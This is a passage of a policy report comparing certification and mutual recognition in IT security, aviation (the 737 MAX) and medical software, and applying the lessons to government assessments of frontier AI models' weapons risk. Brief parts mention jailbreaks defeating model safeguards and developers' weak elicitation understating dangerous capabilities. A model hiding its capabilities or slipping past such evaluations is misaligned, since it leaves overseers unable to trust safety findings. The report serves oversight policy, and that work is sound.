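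1. Blancco compares the new version with the certified one and writes an impact analysis. It describes every change, identifies the design documents, tests and other evidence that each change affects, and concludes whether the change weakens the original assurance.
2. It sends the analysis to the authority that handled the original evaluation. It cannot take the analysis to a different country's authority.
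3. The authority reviews the analysis and decides whether the changes are minor or major.
4. If they are minor, the authority adds the new version to the existing certificate's listing and publishes a short maintenance report. A laboratory becomes involved only if the developer has changed its own working environment, such as its security procedures.
5. If they are major, a laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing any earlier results that still apply. The authority then issues a new certificate, and the new version becomes the baseline for later changes.

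Maintenance saves work but relies heavily on self-assessment. The developer performs the analysis and tests the minor changes, and CCDB explicitly assumes that authorities have an appropriate level of trust in the developer. The home authority receives the complete analysis, but foreign authorities see only the maintenance report, which may omit the developer's technical secrets.

No fixed test determines whether a change is minor. Renaming a product is usually minor, while changing its claimed security functions is usually major. Bug fixes can be either, and several minor changes can together amount to a major one. European certifiers published worked examples for smart cards in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2017) to try to make these decisions more consistent.

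The depth of the original evaluation also affects whether a change counts as minor. At EAL1 the laboratory does not examine source code, so a code change can count as minor because it does not alter the evaluated documents. A shallow evaluation can therefore make later changes easier to approve, even though the authority knows less about the product. Similarly, if an institute had only questioned an AI model through its public interface, the developer could argue that an internal change did not affect the institute's evidence.

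Maintenance normally ends two years after certification, and it does not cover new attack methods. To address those, the developer or sponsor can request a re-assessment, in which the original laboratory tests the unchanged product against current attacks. If the product passes and the sponsor publishes the report, the certificate lasts longer. If it fails, the sponsor must either let the authority publish the lower level of resistance or lose the certificate.

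### Certificates that fall behind

A certificate can stay valid after researchers find serious flaws in the product. The interview *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) reports an analysis by Mariia Bakhtina's team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. Excluding smart cards, about six in ten of the vulnerabilities the team matched to certified products became public after certification. The rest were already public by then, but that does not prove that laboratories missed them. The university's software matches vulnerabilities to products automatically, so some matches may be wrong, and developers may have fixed other flaws before certification.

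*sec-certs* (2023) cites critical vulnerabilities even in products certified at high assurance levels, and argues that they call the purpose of certification into question. It is also hard to tell which other certified products share a flaw, because the relations between certificates are often unclear. Many smart cards combine a certified chip with separately certified software, and a flaw in the chip can affect every card built on it. For such combinations, the German and Dutch certifiers require the oldest certificate in the chain to be re-evaluated every 18 months.

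Bakhtina replies to critics that buyers expect too much of a certificate. It confirms that an accredited laboratory used an agreed process to check the developer's claims about a defined product and configuration. It does not mean that the product is secure in general, or that nobody has found a flaw since. This is a fair defence of the laboratories, but an authority deciding about the product today still has to search for later flaws and check whether the certificate remains in force.

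Evaluations are also slow. When the EU replaced its national schemes, it gave developers 12 months from the new regulation's entry into force to start evaluations under the old rules, and 24 months to finish them. A developer that started on the last permitted day had a year to finish, which roughly indicates how long regulators expected an evaluation to take. If a product changes every few months, the tested version could leave the market before an evaluation of that length ends. Costs are less transparent because developers pay laboratories under private contracts.

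### The European scheme

EUCC has applied since 27 February 2025. According to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*, France issued the first two certificates about six weeks later, one of them for a smart card used in lorries' driving recorders. The old national schemes in the EU have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026. Viou (2026), in *EUCC*, reports that in January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the underlying Cybersecurity Act that would speed up the adoption and maintenance of certification schemes.

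The scheme forbids developers from certifying their own products. Certificates normally last at most five years, and the holder must investigate reported vulnerabilities throughout. If an exploitable flaw has no remedy, the certifier must withdraw the certificate.

The rules on changes became stricter in December 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) classes a change as major if it "may adversely impact" the assurance in the certificate, so the certifier can require re-evaluation without proof of harm. One example it gives is the repair of an exploitable vulnerability. A developer may therefore have to choose between making users safer and keeping the product within its certificate.

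A patch procedure reduces the problem by letting the developer have its update method evaluated along with the product. If a critical flaw later appears, the developer may release the repair immediately but must send it to the laboratory within five working days. The procedure also covers certain minor changes that the developer specified in advance.

A country outside the EU needs a formal agreement before its certificates are recognized under EUCC. The country must have an independent public authority with powers to investigate and impose penalties, and an independent body that accredits certifiers. For certificates at the "high" level, the agreement must also establish mutual checks equivalent to the EU's peer assessments. EU states may continue their existing cooperation with other countries for a limited transition period.

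### What carries over to AI models

A model finding could be as precise as a Common Criteria certificate, and like a security target, it would have to state which weapons risks it left out. The relying state should not let the developer choose that scope, because a company could then claim low risk in biology and leave out radiological weapons. A common protection profile for weapons risk would set the same threats and tests for every developer.

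Re-assessment would also be useful, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards even when the developer has changed nothing. In the EU, a certifier that learns of a vulnerability tells its national authority what the flaw affects and what repairs it needs, but not how to exploit it, and the authority passes the information to its counterparts abroad. AI institutes could share re-assessment results the same way, reporting that a safeguard failed without circulating the prompts that defeated it.

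The impact analysis is much harder to transfer to AI models. Blancco's engineers can usually trace an altered piece of code to the functions and tests that depend on it, though they sometimes miss an effect. Further training can alter a large share of a model's weights, and developers cannot yet reliably tell from the new weights which abilities have changed. Training intended to improve answers about ordinary chemistry might also improve advice on a toxic agent. The developer could describe the training accurately and still leave out that change because it didn't know about it.

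Under the EU's definition, almost every new set of weights would therefore count as a major change, and most models would be obsolete before a year-long re-evaluation ended. Institutes could instead rerun a fixed set of weapons tests after each update, or approve plans for future changes, as medical regulators do. Repeated tests would give the relying authority better evidence than a developer's list of changes, but they could miss a new ability that no test covers.

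## The Boeing 737 MAX: accepting a foreign approval built on the manufacturer's own checks

Aviation authorities, like the members of the Common Criteria arrangement, accept one another's approvals of individual products. In 2017 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted the American approval of a new airliner, the Boeing 737 MAX. That approval rested largely on checks by Boeing's staff. Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

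### How one authority validates another's approval

An authority approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer and the authority first settle which safety rules apply, then agree on certification plans that describe how the manufacturer will show that the design meets those rules. For each rule, someone has to review the evidence and make a formal finding of compliance.

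The manufacturer also needs a certificate from the authority in each market where airlines will register the aircraft. Under a US-EU agreement in force since 2011, EASA validates the certificate issued by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rather than repeating the FAA's work. EASA examines selected points, such as unfamiliar technology or rules that differ from its own, accepts the FAA's findings on the rest, and issues a European certificate. The FAA does the same for Airbus. EASA can only select a feature to examine if it knows the feature exists and why it might matter, and for an American aircraft it learns this mainly from the manufacturer and the FAA.

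American law lets the FAA authorize a manufacturer's employees to determine, on the FAA's behalf, whether an aircraft complies with regulations. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an inquiry by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The FAA office that oversaw the unit had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, and was responsible for five Boeing aircraft families.

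The FAA at first delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the product of an 18-month inquiry by the committee's Democratic staff. The FAA initially kept approval of two of the safety assessments that covered the software later involved in the crashes. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and delegated approval of the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017, and EASA followed later that month.

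### What changed in the software

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they made its handling worse at steep angles to the airflow. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots.

In the early design, MCAS worked only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely fly, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled badly at low speed, close to a stall. On 30 March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's programme leaders approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees. It measured the aircraft's angle to the airflow with a single sensor, and if that sensor was wrong, MCAS could activate repeatedly.

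Boeing did not update its safety analysis as it revised the software. The last safety assessment covered Revision C, which applied only to high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented analysis of risks or failures after Revision C. Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the assessment.

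Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a false activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move it just over one degree in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees within ten. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited this result in internal documents for years but never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. Boeing had assumed that several false activations would be no worse than one, since the crew would correct the stabilizer each time.

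### Who knew about MCAS

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. The minutes record a concern that if they called it a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name only inside the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing 737 function. They also planned to keep a technical presentation to EASA consistent with that description. A Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf agreed to the plan.

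Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its staff had repeatedly mentioned the system to the FAA and foreign regulators, had called it new, and had told them about its extension to low speeds. The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed MCAS but objects that the company played down the system's importance.

An audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, an internal watchdog, found that FAA staff involved in test flights knew about the redesign. But certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed told the auditors that they did not, as Courthouse News reported. The same audit faulted Boeing for not submitting certification documents on the changes, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Hours after Boeing's leaders approved the redesign, the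 company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the chief pilot knew about it.

Less is public about what individual EASA staff knew. During its validation, EASA recommended that Boeing submit an analysis of how single and combined failures would affect the whole aircraft. Boeing prepared one but kept it as an internal document instead of making it a formal part of the certification evidence, and EASA approved the aircraft anyway. The analysis might not have helped, because Boeing based it on Revision C and considered only the worst combination of sensor failures, not the single-sensor failure that occurred in both crashes.

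EASA relied on American findings about MCAS without doing a full examination of its own, and the FAA had delegated some of those findings to Boeing. Patrick Ky, then EASA's executive director, admitted in January 2021 that the agency had been "not doing enough" to assess American aircraft independently, according to Travel Weekly.

### Judging changes against an older design

For the MAX, Boeing applied to amend the 737's 1967 type certificate, as it had for earlier versions, instead of applying for a new one. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, the manufacturer must show that the changed parts of an aircraft, and any parts the changes affect, meet the applicable rules, but it can leave the rest as approved.

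The weakness in MCAS escaped attention because nobody had to reassess the sensors that affected it. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA also examine the parts of an aircraft that can affect whatever has been changed. Boeing also documented much of the MAX by revising papers from the previous model, so the description of MCAS was spread across several documents that went to separate groups within the FAA. No one group could easily see what the whole system might do.

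Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a US Air Force tanker already had a system of that name. The tanker's version drew on at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the controls. The reviewers thought if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood the MAX version, they would probably have demanded a separate study of this use of the stabilizer. The FAA's files contain 88 such studies for the MAX, none specifically about MCAS.

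The inquiries disagree about blame but largely agree that Boeing and the FAA followed the established procedure. The Department of Transportation OIG (2021), the inspector general's office, found that they had, and attributed what it called a significant misunderstanding of MCAS to inadequate guidance and gaps in communication. Senior Republicans on the House committee, in a statement carried by AJOT, also stressed that the FAA had followed its process, but said it now had to re-examine the assumptions it had used. The harsher Democratic report blames "grossly insufficient oversight" and an agency too close to the company it regulated. It argues that the rules themselves are at fault if an aircraft can comply with them and still crash twice in five months. For recognition, the agreement about procedure is more worrying than the dispute over blame, because a foreign authority that had checked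 only whether the FAA followed its own process would have found little wrong.

### The case for and against delegation

Most aviation authorities delegate some of their work to industry. Manufacturers employ specialists whom a government would struggle to hire, and a single aircraft programme produces many long documents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticised the MAX's approval but concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe, as long as the authority stays involved and supervises it properly.

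Aviation's safety record supports delegation. Over the five years before the review, airlines worldwide had about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and in more than ten years only one passenger had died in an American airline accident. The record shows that a system with extensive delegation can be very safe for a long time, but not how much delegation contributed, because safety also depends on pilot training, maintenance and accident investigation.

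The case against concerns the independence of Boeing's checkers and the FAA's capacity to supervise them. The reviewers found signs that Boeing put undue pressure on employees acting for the FAA. Those employees had to try to resolve problems within the company before taking them to the FAA, and had to submit a summary if they spoke to the agency directly. The inspector general concluded in 2021 that the structure of Boeing's unit still did not make its staff independent enough. The FAA's engineers had to make their own findings while supervising Boeing's, with about two technical staff for each aircraft programme. The reviewers suspected, but could not confirm, that some of these staff were recent recruits.

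More government engineers would not have solved every problem, because FAA managers could overrule them. In February 2019 the same FAA office refused to let Boeing remove a layer of copper foil that protected the 787's wings from lightning. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers overruled the office. A relying authority would therefore want to know about disagreements within the home authority as well as how many findings it delegates.

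The problem is not only American. When members of the European Parliament questioned the FAA's delegation of safety checks to Boeing in 2019, some also asked what safeguards separated EASA from European manufacturers, according to BNN Bloomberg (2019).

The strongest criticism in the MCAS case is of what the FAA chose to delegate. The FAA had kept the relevant safety assessments for itself, but delegated them in the last months before certification, after the redesign had made them more important. The reviewers believed FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

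### What Europe examined before the aircraft returned

After the second crash, authorities around the world grounded the MAX, and EASA decided to judge the repaired aircraft itself. Eurasia Review's *EU Watchdog Wants Own Safety Tests On Grounded Boeings* describes this as a break with the convention that the two authorities normally accept each other's assessments. Ky presented four conditions to the European Parliament in September 2019, as City A.M.'s *Boeing 737 Max* reported:

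- EASA would approve Boeing's design changes itself, without delegating the decision to the FAA;
- EASA would complete a broader design review of its own;
- investigators had to understand both accidents fully;
- MAX pilots had to receive adequate training.

The design review covered MCAS, other parts of the flight controls, and how pilots would cope with failures. EASA's own pilots also flew the modified aircraft in September 2020.

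A separate review also reduced reliance on the FAA's second examination, which, like the first, was open to pressure from Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee later found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests that the FAA ran during recertification to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again on 18 November 2020, and EASA followed about ten weeks later, on 27 January 2021. The two authorities required largely the same repairs, including a comparison between both sensors before MCAS could act. But EASA also expressly allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by cutting its power, and it temporarily banned the MAX from certain high-precision approaches. The extra scrutiny therefore led to some different decisions. Members of the European Parliament still questioned Ky about EASA's independence from the FAA two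 days before the aircraft returned, according to Aviation Today (2021).

### Changes to the law and to validation

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions address what went wrong with MCAS. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it might fail, and report later changes to that information. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behavior. The Act also gives the FAA a say in who joins a manufacturer's certification unit and penalizes managers who interfere with the unit's members.

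Reform of the rule on changed designs has been slower. The Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021 and still lists two as open. One is to update the Changed Product Rule so that it deals properly with new technology in old designs.

The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual new MAX aircraft in 2019, then returned part of that work in September 2025, with FAA inspectors and Boeing staff issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The certificates check how each aircraft was built, not its design, but alternating lets the FAA compare its own results with Boeing's.

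EASA kept validation too. In 2019 Ky warned of a "very strong change" in the relationship between the authorities, according to AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019), and in 2021 he promised closer scrutiny of American designs. In practice, EASA examines more of the safety-critical points itself but still accepts many American findings. To duplicate the work fully, Europe would need a second set of specialists for every Boeing aircraft, and America would need the same for every Airbus.

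### Self-assessment inside a government's verdict

EASA received an approval that carried the FAA's authority, but the certificate did not show which findings came from government engineers and which from Boeing employees. Its technical summary could also mislead readers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the summary listed a rule on flight-deck equipment as if it applied to the whole aircraft, when Boeing had applied it only in part.

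A government's finding about an AI model could also depend on the developer's own tests in ways that other governments can't see. An institute might read the developer's test results, or run a few tests of its own and take the rest from the company, and then announce that the model gives no material weapons uplift. Either approach might be reasonable, given how few specialists governments have. But a foreign authority that knew only the conclusion could wrongly assume that the institute had tested the model independently. Two states that relied on the same developer's data could also mistake their agreement for confirmation.

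An agreement could require the home authority to state, for each part of a finding, who ran the test, who checked it and which version of the model they used. On the MAX, such a list would have shown that the safety assessment covered Revision C but the approval was for Revision E. The relying authority would also need the right to choose some parts to examine itself, and its choice should not depend on whether the developer calls a feature new.

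The home authority cannot run every test itself, so it has to choose which to keep. For weapons risk, elicitation is a strong candidate, because a developer that tries less hard to draw out dangerous capabilities gets a more favourable result. The authority should also repeat elicitation after a significant late change to the model, since the FAA gave up its closest checks on MCAS just after Boeing had made the system more powerful. A wrong assessment may also be harder to detect than in aviation. Investigators used flight data to trace both crashes to MCAS within months, but someone who uses a model to plan an attack may leave no evidence that the assessment was wrong.

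## Medical software: approving the developer and its future changes

The FAA relied heavily on Boeing's staff, but it still had to approve each aircraft design. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, tried to go further with software. In 2017 it began a pilot programme to assess companies, with the aim of eventually letting those that did well enough release some products without individual review. The pilot ended in 2022 without any product having skipped the ordinary review. The FDA now uses a narrower tool, approving one product together with a list of changes the manufacturer may make later.

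### Why the FDA wanted to assess companies

The legal framework for American medical devices dates from 1976 and suits hardware best. Manufacturers modify hardware devices every few months to years, while developers modify software every few weeks to months, according to the FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the working model for the pilot. If every significant change needs a new application, a fix that would protect patients may have to wait for review. An FDA official told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, that the agency wanted to replace episodic oversight with something more continuous.

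More than 100 companies applied and the FDA chose nine, including Apple and Fitbit, according to Applied Clinical Trials. The FDA stopped at nine because US agencies need approval from the White House budget office before requesting the same information from ten or more parties.

The FDA planned to appraise each company on five qualities:

- product quality, in development, testing and maintenance;
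- patient safety, as a critical factor in every decision;
- clinical responsibility, including sound clinical evaluation and clear labelling;
- cybersecurity;
- a proactive culture, meaning that the company looks for problems and learns from them.

An appraisal would take two to five days. The appraisers would interview clinical and technical staff, follow a sample of products through the company's processes, and study the metrics the company used to judge its own work. The company would propose those metrics and decide which of its business units to put forward for appraisal. Afterwards it would send the FDA regular summaries, perhaps quarterly, which the agency did not intend to publish.

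A company that did well on all five qualities but had little experience would reach the first of two levels and could sell certain low-risk software without review. A company with a proven record would reach the second level and could also sell certain moderate-risk software without review. Other products would get a shorter review that drew on the appraisal. A merger, a move into a new clinical field or a recurring safety problem could trigger a new appraisal.

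### What the pilot could not do or show

Part of the trouble was legal. The FDA's closing report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), explains that the agency could formally use the new approach only for devices of a new type, and few of the nine companies' products qualified. Any special conditions it set for one of those products would also have applied to later equivalent products from companies that nobody had appraised. The FDA also could not demand more information than existing law required. The companies volunteered a good deal, but in forms that were hard to compare.

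The evidence was also limited. The FDA began its appraisals without fixed criteria, so the results were not specific enough to support decisions. It collected 250 indicators and metrics on matters such as complaints, defects and withdrawn updates, but did not settle on a standard set. It concluded that an appraisal could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Even among low-risk devices, it could not yet identify which ones would need only an appraisal.

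FDA reviewers went back to old applications and used a summary of the company's appraisal in place of some of the software documents. The short summary was the worst option because it raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had no first-hand experience of the appraisals. They could work with a detailed report that they could examine in full, or with a bare statement that the company was precertified, if nobody expected them to check the basis for it. Foreign officials would also lack first-hand experience of the appraisals, so an agreement on developer processes would probably have to either give them the full report or ask them to accept the certificate without question.

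The FDA decided that the approach was impractical without new legislation. In the opinion article *Digital Health Precertification*, Silverman, the agency's former head of device compliance, argues that the approach deserves a second attempt with more support from Congress.

### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application. Under the Common Criteria, an authority decides whether a change is minor or major once the developer has made it, but here the FDA decides beforehand. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts for a plan covering AI software:

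1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
2. The modification protocol gives the method for each change: which data the manufacturer will collect, how it will retrain and test the software, and how it will release the update and inform users. It also fixes the results that the new version must achieve.
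3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep those risks under control.

The plan may cover performance improvements from retraining, new sources of the same kind of input (such as another make of scanner), and some changes in use, such as use for a particular group of the patients the device already serves. A new intended purpose requires fresh approval, and a change to the plan itself generally does too. If an update fails its tests for a reason the manufacturer cannot resolve, it must record the failure and not release the update. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow an authorized plan, and departing from it can make their sale of the device illegal.

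The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If it compared only with the previous version, a series of small declines, each acceptable, could add up to a large one.

The arrangement still relies on self-assessment. The FDA approves the method in advance but does not check each result. The manufacturer runs the tests and keeps the results in its own records, and the FDA does not intend to review those changes again when the company next applies.

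### Inside and outside a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that analyses a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software detects, stays within a set margin of the original. In the example, retraining significantly reduces false alarms and sensitivity stays within the margin, so the manufacturer can release the update without asking the FDA.

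In a second scenario, the manufacturer again retrains the model as the plan allows. False alarms and sensitivity stay the same, but the new version can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but it must first submit a new application because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

The medical manufacturer goes back to the FDA because it wants to sell the new ability. An AI developer would not want to advertise that its model gives better advice on toxic agents, even if it noticed the change. A plan for weapons risk would therefore need tests in areas that an update was not meant to affect.

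Other examples from the FDA show that the method matters as much as the change.

| Device | The plan allows | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum standard | Use of thermal images, or a version for patients instead of clinicians |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes after retraining | Detection of air around the lung as well |
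| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Better settings for a patient group named in the plan | The same improvement, tested against a different reference standard |

An update to Fibresolve shows how loose the limits on a software change can be. Fibresolve reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The study tested both versions on the same 300 patients. For the new version to pass, the comparison had to rule out a loss of ten percentage points in either sensitivity or specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears. The new version also had to meet the original minimums of 30% sensitivity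 and 80% specificity.

Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −1.2 to +9.1 points. Specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%, with an interval from −0.5 to +3.7. The new version passed easily, but the study does not show that it is better, since both intervals include zero. A slightly worse version could also have passed. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer. The company keeps the full training procedure secret, so outsiders can check the results but not how it reached them.

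### The guidance in force and the common principles

The FDA issued the current American guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025, with the same three-part structure. Of 168 AI-enabled devices the agency authorized in 2024, only 28 had such a plan, more than half of them in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

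The FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) agreed five principles for these plans in October 2023. As MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023) sets them out, a plan should:

- stay focused on specific changes within the device's original purpose, with a way to stop or reverse a change that fails;
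- reflect the risks of each change and of all the changes together;
- rest on evidence from before and after each change;
- keep users informed;
- cover the whole life of the product.

None of the three regulators promised to accept a plan that another had authorized, and they expect their procedures to differ. A manufacturer could therefore be allowed to release an update in one country but have to wait in another. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a wider group, has since completed a document on how regulators might adopt such plans. That document, too, offers common principles for regulators that write their own rules.

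### One audit, several product decisions

Regulators have gone further in sharing audits of manufacturers. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in full operation since 2017, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can all use one audit of a manufacturer's quality system (its procedures for designing, making and monitoring products). Manufacturers pay private organizations to conduct the audits, and the participating regulators assess those organizations. Each three-year cycle starts with a full audit, followed by shorter annual audits.

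The auditors check the manufacturer against ISO 13485, an international standard for medical device quality systems, and against the extra requirements of each country where it sells. A new regulation brought the American rules closer to ISO 13485 by incorporating it on 2 February 2026, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

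The countries share the audit but make their own decisions about products. The FDA can use the audit report instead of a routine inspection, but it can still inspect a company it suspects of a problem, and the report doesn't replace FDA authorization for devices that need it. Canada requires the audit certificate for all but the lowest-risk devices, but decides separately whether to license each product. The precertification pilot would have gone further by letting a good appraisal replace some product decisions.

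A single audit of an AI developer could work the same way. Auditors could check whether the company records which version it tested, protects its test questions from leaks, and gives safety staff the power to delay a release. A state that wanted deeper scrutiny could add requirements to the common audit instead of sending a second team. Each state would still decide what to do about a particular model. States would save less work than if they fully recognized the developer's process, but an audit that missed a problem would not commit any of them to accepting a dangerous model.

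### Whether a good process predicts a safe product

The FDA based its pilot on the premise that companies which consistently follow good software practices produce safe and effective products. It never tested this premise. Doing so would have required comparing malfunctions and patient injuries between companies with strong and weak appraisals, but the agency had only nine volunteer companies and few devices.

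The premise is plausible up to a point. A company that rechecks old features after every update will catch faults that a careless competitor misses. The FDA also learned more from figures on how well a process worked over time than from the written procedures. That is a reason to audit results rather than only read policies, including the safety frameworks that AI developers publish.

But a company can measure the wrong thing. In one of the FDA's examples, a company that wants more people to use its software tracks how quickly it brings changes to market and how users feel about new features. Both measures could improve while the product became less safe. Boeing and the FAA largely followed their procedures and still missed the danger in MCAS. A bad process is therefore stronger evidence than a good one, because a developer that cannot say which model it tested has no basis for calling that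 model safe, while a developer with perfect records may still have run the wrong tests.

The FDA also expected monitoring after release to catch some of the problems that a lighter review missed. But *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because companies do not have to report it. With weapons misuse, the first clear sign of a problem could be an attack. States could reasonably rely on a process audit for record-keeping, version control and incident response, but they would still need to test directly what each major model can do.

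### Can weapons tests have limits fixed in advance?

Some limits can be set in advance, as Amazon's threshold for material uplift already is. For safeguards, a plan could set a maximum share of harmful requests that a model may answer under each of several known attacks. The limits would need to be separate because an average can hide a new weakness. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average compliance with harmful requests fell between its two versions, although one attack had become much more effective.

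A medical device manufacturer has to show that its product performs well, so careless testing usually works against it. In a weapons test, weak elicitation helps the developer because it can make the model look less capable. The plan would therefore have to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the testers' time along with the limit. Since the best settings vary from model to model, the home authority would also need the right to test the model more intensively than the plan required.

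Trials with people are also too slow and expensive to repeat for every update. Fibresolve's manufacturer could run two versions on the same scans, but a person who has planned an attack with one model cannot approach the task afresh with the next. Suppose half the participants succeed with either version, and testers want to rule out a rise of ten percentage points at the 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of passing an update that is no more dangerous. They would need about 310 people per version for a single weapons domain, by the standard formula. That is more people in total than took part in the Amazon study. Developers would have to use automated question sets for routine updates, and a limit on those scores can only protect people if testers know roughly how much real uplift a given score represents.

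Medical plans also depend on a narrow intended purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks. The FDA is still working out how to handle such models in medical devices. In August 2026 it asked for comments on how to assess and monitor devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026), and RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposed approach as "competency-based".

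For frontier models, a plan could reasonably cover a stricter filter, stronger account checks or a small round of training with a defined aim, each followed by a fixed set of tests for weapons risk. A newly trained base model, access to specialized biology software or looser safeguards for selected customers would need a new assessment. Publishing the weights would also need one, since a developer cannot reverse it.

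## Frontier AI developers' safety processes under EU, Californian and White House rules

Rules for frontier AI have come to centre on company procedures, whereas the FDA never let its approval of a company replace the review of that company's products. The EU has a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, California has a law known as SB 53, and six companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. Under all three, developers do most of the testing for weapons uplift, and the main difference is who examines their work.

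A foreign state that recognized a developer's process could be accepting any of three claims. The weakest is that the company has written procedures covering everything the rules require. A stronger claim is that the company follows those procedures, which an auditor with access to records could confirm. The third is that the procedures lead to correct decisions about dangerous models. A relying authority mostly wants to know whether this third claim is true, and nobody can establish that without testing some of the models.

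### The argument for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers as organizations, not to particular models or uses. Ball has since worked in the White House's science office and at OpenAI.

They mainly object to the thresholds that determine which models a law covers. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from a new kind of training after the initial run and from longer reasoning before each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. Computing power is also hard to count.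 For example, a regulator would have to decide whether to include the computing used to produce artificial training data, or a training run that failed and had to restart. A law could instead cover models with dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities.

Companies change more slowly than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, whatever it builds. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. By contrast, a drug manufacturer's actions rarely make a medicine riskier after it leaves the factory.

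Some risks also arise only when models are used together. Suppose a company has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model that has it. A state that recognized separate findings about each model could miss the serious risk that the two could create together.

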